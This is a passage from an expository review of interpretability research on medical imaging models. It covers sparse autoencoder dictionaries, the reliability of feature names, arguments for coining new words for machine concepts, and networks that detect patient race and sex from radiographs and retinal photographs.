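$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The list $z$ is much longer than $x$, often 8 or 16 times as long. Under the top-k rule, the computer keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each image and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the entries that remain:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

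Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. Some designs replace the fixed $k$ with a penalty, $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, that grows with the total strength of the active entries.

Suppose the dictionary already contains the directions for the same three findings and the encoder measures overlaps. For the woman with only an effusion, the strengths are 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds her activations perfectly from one entry. If she also has a pacemaker, the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The rebuilt activations point in the right direction but have only half the correct length, so the error is 0.25.

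A fourth entry that points halfway between fluid and pacemaker would reduce this error to zero, with one active entry instead of two. Training can therefore favour an entry for the combination, even though the network built its representation from two separate findings. Shi and colleagues report a similar result by Makelov and colleagues, who generated data from two clusters and found that a dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary with two.

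Each dictionary entry still needs a name. To find one, a person looks at the images that activate the entry most strongly and describes what they have in common. Because a dictionary can have thousands of entries, researchers increasingly use a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text, to write the descriptions. They can then check each description by testing whether it distinguishes the images that activate the entry from those that don't.

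### Dictionaries for scans and radiographs

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, built dictionaries for two foundation models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. They used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans and kept the scans from three institutions for testing. Their Matryoshka autoencoders nested small dictionaries for coarse structure inside larger ones for detail. The largest dictionary had 8,192 entries, compared with 1,536 activations in BiomedParse and 1,024 in DINOv3.

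The reconstructions accounted for up to 94.1% of the variance in BiomedParse's activations and up to 84.1% in DINOv3's. When used to identify anatomy, the ten most useful features from BiomedParse reached an AUC of about 0.80, or 87.8% of the full representation's 0.907. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the ten features preserved about 73% of the full representation's advantage over guessing.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately even when they contain little useful information. In a control experiment, autoencoders trained on activations from a copy of BiomedParse with random weights reconstructed them with an R² of up to 0.915, but the autoencoders' features identified anatomy with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65.

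Wesp and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, to name features from BiomedParse and DINOv3. They chose the 100 features from each model whose top images had the most consistent and specific anatomy. One run of MedGemma described each feature, and a second run tried to pick that description from five candidates. It chose correctly for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, compared with an expected 20 for each model by guessing. The names covered the type of scan, the viewing plane, anatomy and patient demographics. The dataset excluded diseased patients, so the experiment did not test whether the method finds features of disease.

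*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) used images that do show disease. It trained an autoencoder on MedCLIP, a model that had learned from chest radiographs and their reports, and expanded MedCLIP's 512 activations into 8,192 entries. Only about 16 entries were active for a typical CheXpert image, yet they explained 98% of the variance. Thirty percent of the entries were dead, meaning they never became active.

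The team measured how each unit's activity correlated with the 14 CheXpert labels. They used entropy to summarise how widely those correlations were spread, with low entropy meaning that they concentrated on one label. Average entropy fell from 2.38 bits for MedCLIP's own units to 2.25 for the dictionary entries, roughly equivalent to going from an even spread over 5.2 labels to one over 4.8. By this measure, the typical entry was only slightly more specific than the typical unit.

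MedGemma again supplied the names. The researchers then gave it each name with a set of images, half of which activated the entry, and asked which images matched. Guessing would be right half the time. The best name, which described severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air and air under the skin, had an accuracy of 82%. Accuracy was about 70% or more for 21 different names, compared with two for MedCLIP's original units. That count overstates the dictionary's advantage, because the dictionary has 16 times as many units. However, accuracies also tended to be higher for the dictionary than for the original units or for entries with shuffled names, and this comparison does not depend on the number of units.

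One of the 21 names described a large left-sided effusion, the running example in these sections. That description classified 73% of the test images correctly. Four other names described right-sided effusions that differed in details such as whether the fluid was trapped in pockets. Several names combined a disease with equipment, such as a collapsed lung with tubes. Such a name might describe a feature that combines the two, or MedGemma might have mentioned tubes because many patients with a collapsed lung have them.

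Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that features add up, which Renzulli and colleagues also tested. They placed two radiographs on one canvas and found that a weighted sum of the two separate representations matched the combined one with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction). This is weak evidence that disease features add up, because a network that averages its feature maps over all positions could give the same result just from each radiograph filling part of the canvas.

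### Mammograms and tissue slides

Several groups have built dictionaries for mammograms. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained one on the activations for small regions of mammograms in Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their reports. Where the entries most associated with masses and suspicious calcifications were active often matched the regions that people had marked. The dictionary also revealed several confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions.

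*Mammo-FM* (2025) expands 2,048 activations at each position of a mammogram into 16,384 entries and uses them to explain predictions of cancer risk. The researchers ranked the entries by their Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by how much each input changes it on average. They call the ranking causal, but at most it shows what causes the model's prediction, since an entry can raise the predicted risk without corresponding to anything that causes cancer.

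Tissue slides are so large that pathology networks usually process them in small tiles. *SCALE* (2026) expands the 1,536 activations for each tile into 12,288 entries and treats every entry as a candidate for a concept about tissue structure. The entries are only candidates because the training objective contains just the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, neither of which requires an entry to match a concept. *EXPOSE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for pathology features that people can explain and that hold up across domains.

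### A feature that changes a model's answers

Researchers can also use a dictionary to test whether a model relies on a feature, by removing that feature. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this to find out why medical vision-language models change their answers when someone rewords a question. For example, a model may answer "no" when asked whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax and "yes" when asked whether the same X-ray shows a collapsed lung, which is the same condition.

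The researchers collected 158 such reversals by the 4B version of MedGemma. They analysed layer 17 with an existing dictionary of 16,384 entries, trained on the general-purpose model MedGemma is based on. Entry 3818 often changed more than almost any other between the two wordings. Systematic changes to the questions suggested that this entry measures how formal a question is. Its value was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" A formal question containing the word "evidence" gave 342 and a casual question containing it gave 68, so the entry was not simply detecting that word. The model was more inclined to answer "no" when the entry was active.

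The team then subtracted the change in this one feature from the activations for the reworded question. On average, this reversed 44.8% of the shift in the model's preference between "yes" and "no", and it restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. On a larger set, setting the feature to zero for every question lowered the rate of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8%, but accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Setting a random feature to zero had no effect.

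A model can also give consistent answers by ignoring the image. To check for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each radiograph with a blank one. The original model gave the same answer 66.4% of the time, and the altered model 63.1%, so the improvement did not come from ignoring the image more often.

Rewriting every question in a standard form, a much simpler remedy, achieved part of the same benefit. It lowered the rate of changed answers to 12.4%, and combining it with the altered feature lowered the rate to 9.2%. The dictionary was therefore mainly useful for explaining the problem. The explanation is partial, since other features also contributed, and it covers one layer of one model. Other researchers have used sparse features to make a network rely less on chest drains.

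### How reliable the names are

The studies do not show what share of a whole dictionary lacks a usable name. Wesp and colleagues tested about 1% of each dictionary and chose the features most likely to succeed, yet MedGemma still failed in its second run to pick the right description for 30 of BiomedParse's 100 features and 17 of DINOv3's. Renzulli and colleagues found 21 distinct names with an accuracy of about 70% or more in a dictionary of 8,192 entries. The 25% failure rate in Wu and colleagues' *DeepMiner* study is for influential single units, so it is not directly comparable.

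No clinicians checked the names in the studies by Wesp and Renzulli, though both teams recommend it. MedGemma both wrote and judged the descriptions, so a consistent mistake could pass the test. In the study by Wesp and colleagues, the judging step also used the images that had produced the description, so a name that fitted only those images could still pass. A vision-language model will usually produce a description even if no medical term fits, so a feature may be described as a familiar finding when it is something else. Researchers disagree about whether coining new words would help.

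Experiments on language models suggest that a good naming score can be weak evidence of a dictionary's quality. Shi and colleagues describe a control by Korznikov and colleagues, who left parts of an autoencoder at their random starting values and trained only the rest. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 on automatic naming, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Any direction has some images or sentences that activate it most, and those examples may have enough in common for a plausible description.

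Other tests do separate learned features from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a network that predicted chess moves, then checked them against the known positions of the pieces. The best dictionary scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, while a dictionary for an untrained network scored 0.01. Linear probes trained to find the pieces reached 0.98. A probe is therefore likely to be the better tool if a hospital already suspects that a model detects a particular drain or scanner. A dictionary is more useful for suggesting features nobody thought to look for.

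Two dictionaries for the same model can also differ. Different sets of directions may reconstruct the activations about equally well, which is similar to the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in diagnostic networks. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary's size, training objective and random starting values all affect which entries reappear. Some studies find that groups of entries cover the same stable region of the representation even when individual directions change. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to prostate cancer grading, cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A hospital that names entry 1,859 in one dictionary may find no matching entry after retraining the dictionary.

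### What a dictionary can miss

Training does little to make an autoencoder represent rare findings. If two findings have the same strength when present, one that appears in half of all images contributes about 25 times as much variance as one that appears in 1%. Leaving out the rare finding therefore adds much less to the reconstruction error, although that finding may matter more to the patient.

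Korznikov and colleagues measured such omissions in artificial data, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with as many entries. When all features were equally common, two widely used designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. A plain top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while a Matryoshka autoencoder, the type that Wesp and colleagues used, recovered 0.03%. When some features were much more common than others, no design recovered more than 43%, and two designs recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features. The directions in this test were random and independent, unlike medical findings, and Matryoshka designs do better on some other tests. Still, a dictionary with an R² of 0.94 may have missed the features a network uses.

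The part of the activations that a dictionary leaves out may also affect the output. Shi and colleagues discuss an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on a language model, in which one component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in a concept's representation. Swapping this component for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. If medical models behave similarly, the 6% of variance missing from the best BiomedParse reconstruction could still affect a diagnosis.

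Finally, some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which take up two dimensions. A medical network might represent the stage of the heartbeat in a similar way. Suppose a dictionary has four directions evenly spaced around such a circle and uses one at a time. For a stage midway between two directions, it misses half of the squared length of the network's representation. With twelve directions, the loss falls to 7%, but the dictionary now has twelve entries for one feature. Someone who named each entry separately might conclude that the network detects twelve different things.

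## Whether every machine feature can be put into words

Radiologists and vision-language models have mostly named features with existing medical terms. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words. The paper is mainly about language models, but its argument applies to any network whose features people want to discuss.

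### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue from the assumption that people and machines divide the world into different categories. Human words mark the divisions that people find useful. Anyone who wants to understand or control a machine needs to refer to the machine's categories, but many of these have no name. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people should coin new words (neologisms), both for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines lack.

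They picture two overlapping circles, with machine concepts in $M$ and human concepts in $H$. A detector for the hidden corner at the base of the lung would belong in the overlap, $M \cap H$. A predictive texture that nobody has described would belong in $M - H$. Concepts that only people have belong in $H - M$. For a network given one radiograph per patient, these would include the idea that someone is worse than yesterday.

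Hewitt and colleagues also warn that the overlap is smaller than it looks, because a familiar label hides differences. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity indicated fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would label it $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Suppose a unit in a diagnostic network is active in 90 of 100 patients with effusions, and also in 30 of 40 patients whose fluid has gone but who still have a chest drain. A doctor who knows the unit as "effusion" would not expect those 30 activations, but might look for them if it were labelled $\text{effusion}_M$.

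A useful new word has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. It should also refer to something just beyond what the learner already knows. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a word may only let people refer to a concept without understanding it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "our words mark our own categories" to "our words cannot describe other categories", because people routinely describe unfamiliar things by combining familiar words. The pathologists, for example, formed the new name "tumour adipose feature" from three existing words.

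### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The main evidence that machines have concepts people lack, and that people can learn them, comes from chess. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for new chess concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

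AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers treated a concept as a direction $v$ in the activations that is more strongly present along the preferred line. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and a worse one, the computer solves

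$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

The norm $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, and minimising it favours directions that involve few units. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a meaningful solution must also be non-zero. The inequality is reversed for concepts that explain what a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

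This produced many directions, including known ideas and quirks of single positions, so the team applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished version's moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from activation patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from those in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. Because the novelty filter compares games, it could pass an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play.

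The four grandmasters were current or former world champions in some form of chess. They each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a label or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
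|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept involved improving the placement of pieces to prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, White attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square that the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept but doubt that their description captures all of it, and they concede that it is not obvious what its puzzles have in common.

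Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes that fit these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

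Even a real gain could have come about because the new puzzles were easier, or because the lesson simply encouraged the players to look for strange moves. When Schut and colleagues taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions, and the concept lessons worked better. They report no such comparison for the grandmasters. They call the human study a proof of concept and recommend a larger one.

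The study also supports only part of the case for neologisms. If the players did learn something new, machines have teachable concepts that even experts lack. But the players learned from examples alone, so teaching them did not require a new word. A word would be useful later, when one player wanted to discuss the idea with another.

### Whether a long description is enough

One objection is that existing words can describe any feature if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are hard to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words such as "houseboat". This reply reduces the "can't" in their title to a claim about convenience, though convenience matters to a radiologist with a hundred images to read.

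*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) compares new words with a model's own descriptions of them, using a small language model, Gemma-3-4B. The researchers invented a word for each of seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. The model turns every word into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained only the list for each new word. They then asked the model what each word meant and used its reply in place of the word in new requests.

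On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples. The model's long descriptions moved it 83% of the way, and the best single synonyms 39%. For wrong answers, descriptions worked better than the new word (127% against 103%), but for answers that overused the word "like", they worked much worse (32% against 103%).

A familiar word can mislead when a model uses it in an unfamiliar sense. The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers, but an English speaker would not guess that "lack" means "brief". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened answers from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

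These experiments give only indirect evidence about unnamed features. The researchers chose behaviours that people can already describe, and they measured how each word affected a model, not a person's understanding. The rule that adds up a hundred weak cues is a harder case, because ordinary words can describe it fully without helping a doctor apply it. Naming the sum "pattern K" would make it easier to discuss but wouldn't help the doctor recognise it.

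### Whether larger models will come to share human concepts

Another objection is that the problem will disappear as models grow, because human concepts are useful for describing the world and a model that predicts the world well enough should arrive at them too. AlphaZero offers some support for this. It had never seen a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play, yet McGrath and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its activations.

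Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human performance, but will widen as machines surpass it. They also expect adversarial examples to persist. They assume that better performance comes from new concepts, but Schut and colleagues point out that a machine can also outperform people through raw computing power or by reasoning differently with knowledge people already have.

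Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Probes detected the concepts with up to about 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% in a late one. They conclude that the network's representations become less like human concepts as they become more useful for choosing moves.

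That result compares layers within a single network, so it cannot show what happens as networks grow. The decline may simply mean that once the network has used a concept to choose a move, its later layers no longer need to keep the concept in a form that a probe can read. Probes were also less accurate when the pieces started in shuffled positions, which suggests that part of what they detected was tied to familiar arrangements.

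Networks could also learn the same features as one another without learning the concepts people use. If a texture is the best predictor of a disease, every sufficiently good network might learn it, even if radiologists have no word for it. In medicine, how closely a network's features match human concepts probably depends on its training labels. Training on labels from radiologists' reports favours known signs more than training to predict survival does.

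### Explanatory optimism

Another view is that machines have unfamiliar concepts, but people can understand them with the right explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system within some class of complexity, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The opposite possibility is that networks depend on "alien concepts", which affect the output but which nobody could translate into human terms.

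Explanatory optimism is a conjecture. The paper gives no argument that it is true and does not define the class of complexity. The conjecture draws on computing, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. People might similarly be able to understand any explanation if they had enough time, notes and tools. The conjecture is also hard to test, because failing to find an explanation does not show that none exists.

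This view is compatible with the case for new words, since a good explanation may introduce some. It fits less well with what a clinic needs. A doctor with a computer and an afternoon could check every step of the rule with a hundred cues. Under explanatory optimism, that would be a success even if she could never use the rule while reading a scan.

The paper also links understanding to compression, because a good explanation uses a regularity to replace a long list of observations with a short statement. If the hundred cues all lay along the edge of the pleura, the membrane around the lung, a doctor could replace the list with one sentence about that edge. But there might be no explanation shorter than the list if the cues were scattered without any pattern.

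### Features that come from the processing

All these positions treat a predictive feature as something in the world that people might learn to see. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed that some features may instead be artefacts, patterns that arise when a network processes an image. He compares them to lens flare, the bright spots that appear when sunlight scatters inside a camera. The spots match no object in the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can use them to tell where the sun is.

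A convolutional network can create such patterns when it shrinks its maps. If a row of values alternates between bright and dark and the network keeps every second value, the result is uniformly bright, or uniformly dark if the image shifts by one pixel. The brightness of the smaller map carries information about a fine texture, but it also depends on how the image lines up with the grid. Gorton and Lewis propose that overlapping features interfere with one another. This interference could be another source of artefacts, because it comes from how the network stores information.

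If Buckner is right about a particular feature, its explanation lies in the network or the scanner, and researchers who search the tissue for a new clinical sign will not find one. Discarding the feature could waste real information, but relying on it without knowing its cause could lead to errors when the processing changes. Researchers could check whether networks of a different design use the same pattern. A pattern that appears in only one design is more likely to be an artefact. Finding it in several designs is weaker evidence that it is real, because many designs shrink their maps in similar ways and could produce the same artefact.

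### A reader who cannot describe the pattern

Suppose a radiologist looks at radiographs one at a time and guesses whether each one activates a certain unnamed feature in a neural network. After each guess, she learns only whether she was right. Eventually she is right 90% of the time on new images, but she cannot say what she is looking for. This is plausible, since radiologists can make some judgements after seeing an image for half a second.

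Her score alone does not show that she has learned the feature. Imagine 1,000 radiographs, with the feature active in half of them. If a chest drain is visible in 450 of the active images and 50 of the others, a person who only looks for drains will also be right 90% of the time. The 100 images that have either a drain or the active feature, but not both, can show whether she is relying on drains. If she still matches the network on most of those, she has learned something other than the drain.

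Even then, she has neither named nor understood the feature, though she could easily name it. She might call it "pattern K", train a colleague with the same feedback and find that they agree about new images. People could then use and teach K as a concept, even though no description of it exists. "Pattern K" would be the kind of word Hewitt and colleagues want, and the two readers could use it to discuss whether the pattern is more common in older patients or disappears after treatment.

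Neither reader would understand the feature just by having a name for it, if understanding means grasping an accurate explanation, because neither could say whether K reflects a disease, a type of scanner or something else. The grandmasters were somewhat better off, because they could give reasons for individual moves even when they could not say what the puzzles had in common.

Her success also shows that people can learn a machine's category without any description. It does not refute explanatory optimism, because someone may later find an explanation that she lacks. It counts against the idea that K exists only inside the network, since she learned K, or something closely related to it, from the images alone. But K could still be an artefact of the scanner, and without an explanation she could not predict whether her scores would stay accurate after the hospital bought a new scanner.

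## Information in medical images that clinicians do not perceive

Ordinary medical images contain information that the doctors who read them every day do not notice. Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest radiograph, and a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In mammograms, they respond to fine detail that radiologists do not need. Researchers have explained only part of what these networks detect. Radiologists also respond to something in mammograms that they cannot locate or describe.

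### Race in radiographs

Radiologists widely believed that an X-ray gives no clue to a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a collection at Emory University. The labels were patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a measure of genetic ancestry.

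On new patients from the same collection, the AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. On patients from the other two collections, they were 0.91 to 0.98. Other networks distinguished Black from White patients on neck radiographs (AUC 0.91), mammograms (0.81) and chest CT scans (0.96, and 0.87 to 0.90 on scans from other sources).

People are far worse than neural networks at identifying race from chest radiographs. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three experienced chest radiologists to judge race from 480 radiographs. The radiologists, who had no practice or feedback on the task beforehand, did only marginally better than guessing. A weighted sum of the activations of CheXzero, a foundation model that was not trained to predict race, identified Black patients with an AUC of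 0.78.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Black and White patients differ on average in bone density, for example, and some diseases are more common in one group than another. If such a difference explained the result, it should predict race by itself, or the network should fail when the researchers removed it. The table gives AUCs for identifying Black patients.

| Information available to the model | Source of the data | AUC |
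|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Emory radiographs | 0.65 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | MIMIC-CXR | 0.50 |
| Radiographs without the brightest areas, such as bone | MIMIC-CXR | 0.96 |
| Only radiographs with no abnormal finding | MIMIC-CXR | 0.94 |

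None of these factors alone comes close to explaining an AUC of 0.97. The test of bone was imperfect because cutting off the brightest 40% of the brightness scale may have left some bone visible. A network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with equal rates of disease reached an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the labels suggest, or the balancing may have left too few images to learn from. Several weak factors could also add up, as the hundred cues did in the earlier example, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination may be partly responsible.

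### Race in images that no longer look like radiographs

The team also degraded the images to find out where the information about race was. Filters that removed gradual changes in brightness left only edges and fine texture. Networks still predicted race well from these images, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. Filters that removed fine detail had little effect on the predictions until the images were badly blurred.

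The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the resolution was lowered to 160 by 160 pixels. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves 16 brightness values for the whole chest, the networks did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and it fell to between 0.64 and 0.72 on one set of blurred images.

The information was also spread across the image. The researchers divided the radiographs into a grid of nine squares, and removing any one square reduced performance only slightly. In most cases, the model performed almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. When they covered the regions that heat maps marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

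Many of these tests used networks trained on the altered images, so they show that information about race is present in many parts of a radiograph, at both coarse and fine scales, but not which part a network uses when it has the complete image. A network could produce these results by adding up many weak cues, or by using a single property that affects the whole image, such as the way an imaging machine processes brightness.

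### How staff and machines produce the image

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that differences in imaging practice explained why their networks could predict race. Networks trained on images from one hospital location or one type of equipment could still predict it, and the team presumed that staff had imaged patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert the same way regardless of race.

Later work has weakened that presumption. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links predictions of race to technical settings and reports that correcting for these settings reduces underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely reporting that a sick patient is healthy.

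Suppose a hospital uses a portable machine for 60% of its Black patients and 40% of its White patients. A network that detected only the type of machine would predict race with an AUC of 0.6. An association of this size can influence a network, but reaching an AUC of 0.97 would take several such associations or much larger ones, so acquisition settings are a partial explanation.

A radiograph also carries information about race in its overall distribution of brightness. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the anatomy, kept only a count of how many pixels had each brightness value, and found that race could still be identified from these counts. This is consistent with the failure of average brightness in the table, because images with the same average can have different counts. If every pixel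 in one image has a value of 100, and half the pixels in another have 50 and half 150, both images average 100. The finding narrows the search for the source of the information, but the counts could reflect the machine, its software or the patient's body.

In heart MRI, much of the information that networks use to identify a patient's race lies outside the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, published in 2025, reports that networks distinguished Black from White patients with very high accuracy from a single image. Accuracy remained high when the researchers removed the heart from the image, but fell when they cropped the image tightly around it. Heat maps highlighted image artefacts and fat under the skin. A network may well combine cues from the patient's body, such as fat, with artefacts from the scanner.

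*RadDiff* (2026) is a method that describes in words how two sets of radiographs differ. Its developers trained a network to predict race, using 15,000 radiographs, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients. They then compared images that the network assigned to White or Asian patients with more than 95% confidence. The descriptions were more about the circumstances of the imaging than about anatomy, and the developers conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. The method cannot support so strong a conclusion, because the network may not use the differences described, and a faint texture with no name is unlikely to appear in a description.

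### Whether diagnosis depends on race

A diagnostic network can encode a patient's race without relying on it to make a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different health outcomes, but their experiments tested only whether models could recognise race.

Networks do not seem to need racially varied training data to encode race. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports an AUC of 0.95 for a network trained to predict race from mammograms. Networks first trained to estimate breast density and then adapted to predict race reached 0.79 to 0.83. Including variation in race in the density training made no substantial difference.

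Diagnostic performance also differs between groups. Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on 666 CheXpert radiographs and found that it detected effusions about as well as radiologists, with an AUC of 0.94. But the share of missed diagnoses varied more between groups for CheXzero than for three radiologists who read the same images. In 2024, a team including Yang and Gichoya found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, a news story republished by Everyday AI. One would expect this correlation if models used race as a shortcut, but it could also arise if another property of the models, such as sensitivity to acquisition settings, affected both demographic prediction and the diagnostic gaps.

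*AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an analysis of 127,118 chest radiographs. The disease-related features in a foundation model's representation differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients. The model's use of demographic information might explain these differences, but they would also appear if the groups differed in how common or severe their diseases were.

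Glocker and colleagues, whose Stanford-trained network missed more effusions in Black patients than in White patients, tried to separate these possibilities. Part of the disparity disappeared when they corrected the test data for differences in the groups' makeup and disease rates. They also concluded that reading race out of a diagnostic network does not establish that the network uses it, so these studies do not prove that encoded race causes the unequal performance.

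### Sex in retinal photographs

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network on almost 1.8 million retinal photographs to predict several risk factors for heart disease. The network could also predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, although eye specialists had not expected a retinal photograph to reveal it.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used a commercial service that designs and trains networks without requiring the user to program. With 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, their network reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Its accuracy was still 77% on 714 photographs the team had set aside as too poor in quality to grade.

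The network was 78.6% accurate on 252 patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Many had disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that provides the sharpest vision. The network was right for 69.4% of these patients and 85.4% of the others. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the fovea. But disease at the fovea may also come with changes elsewhere in the eye, so the comparison does not isolate the fovea's effect.

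Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used images of every quality from an eye clinic in Bern and obtained an AUC of 0.80. In a random sample, the network was right for 145 of 206 photographs in which the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the area around the fovea) were visible, but for only 25 of 54 in which they were not. The team concludes that a network does better than chance only when these structures are visible, although 54 photographs are too few to rule out an accuracy of nearly 60% without them.

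Three-dimensional scans of the retina gave a higher AUC of 0.90, or 0.95 for healthy eyes. Heat maps of these scans highlighted the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. Munk and colleagues note that men have, on average, a thicker choroid and retina and a smaller fovea. These differences were already known and named, but the study did not test how much of the network's performance they explain.

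### Attempts to teach people the difference

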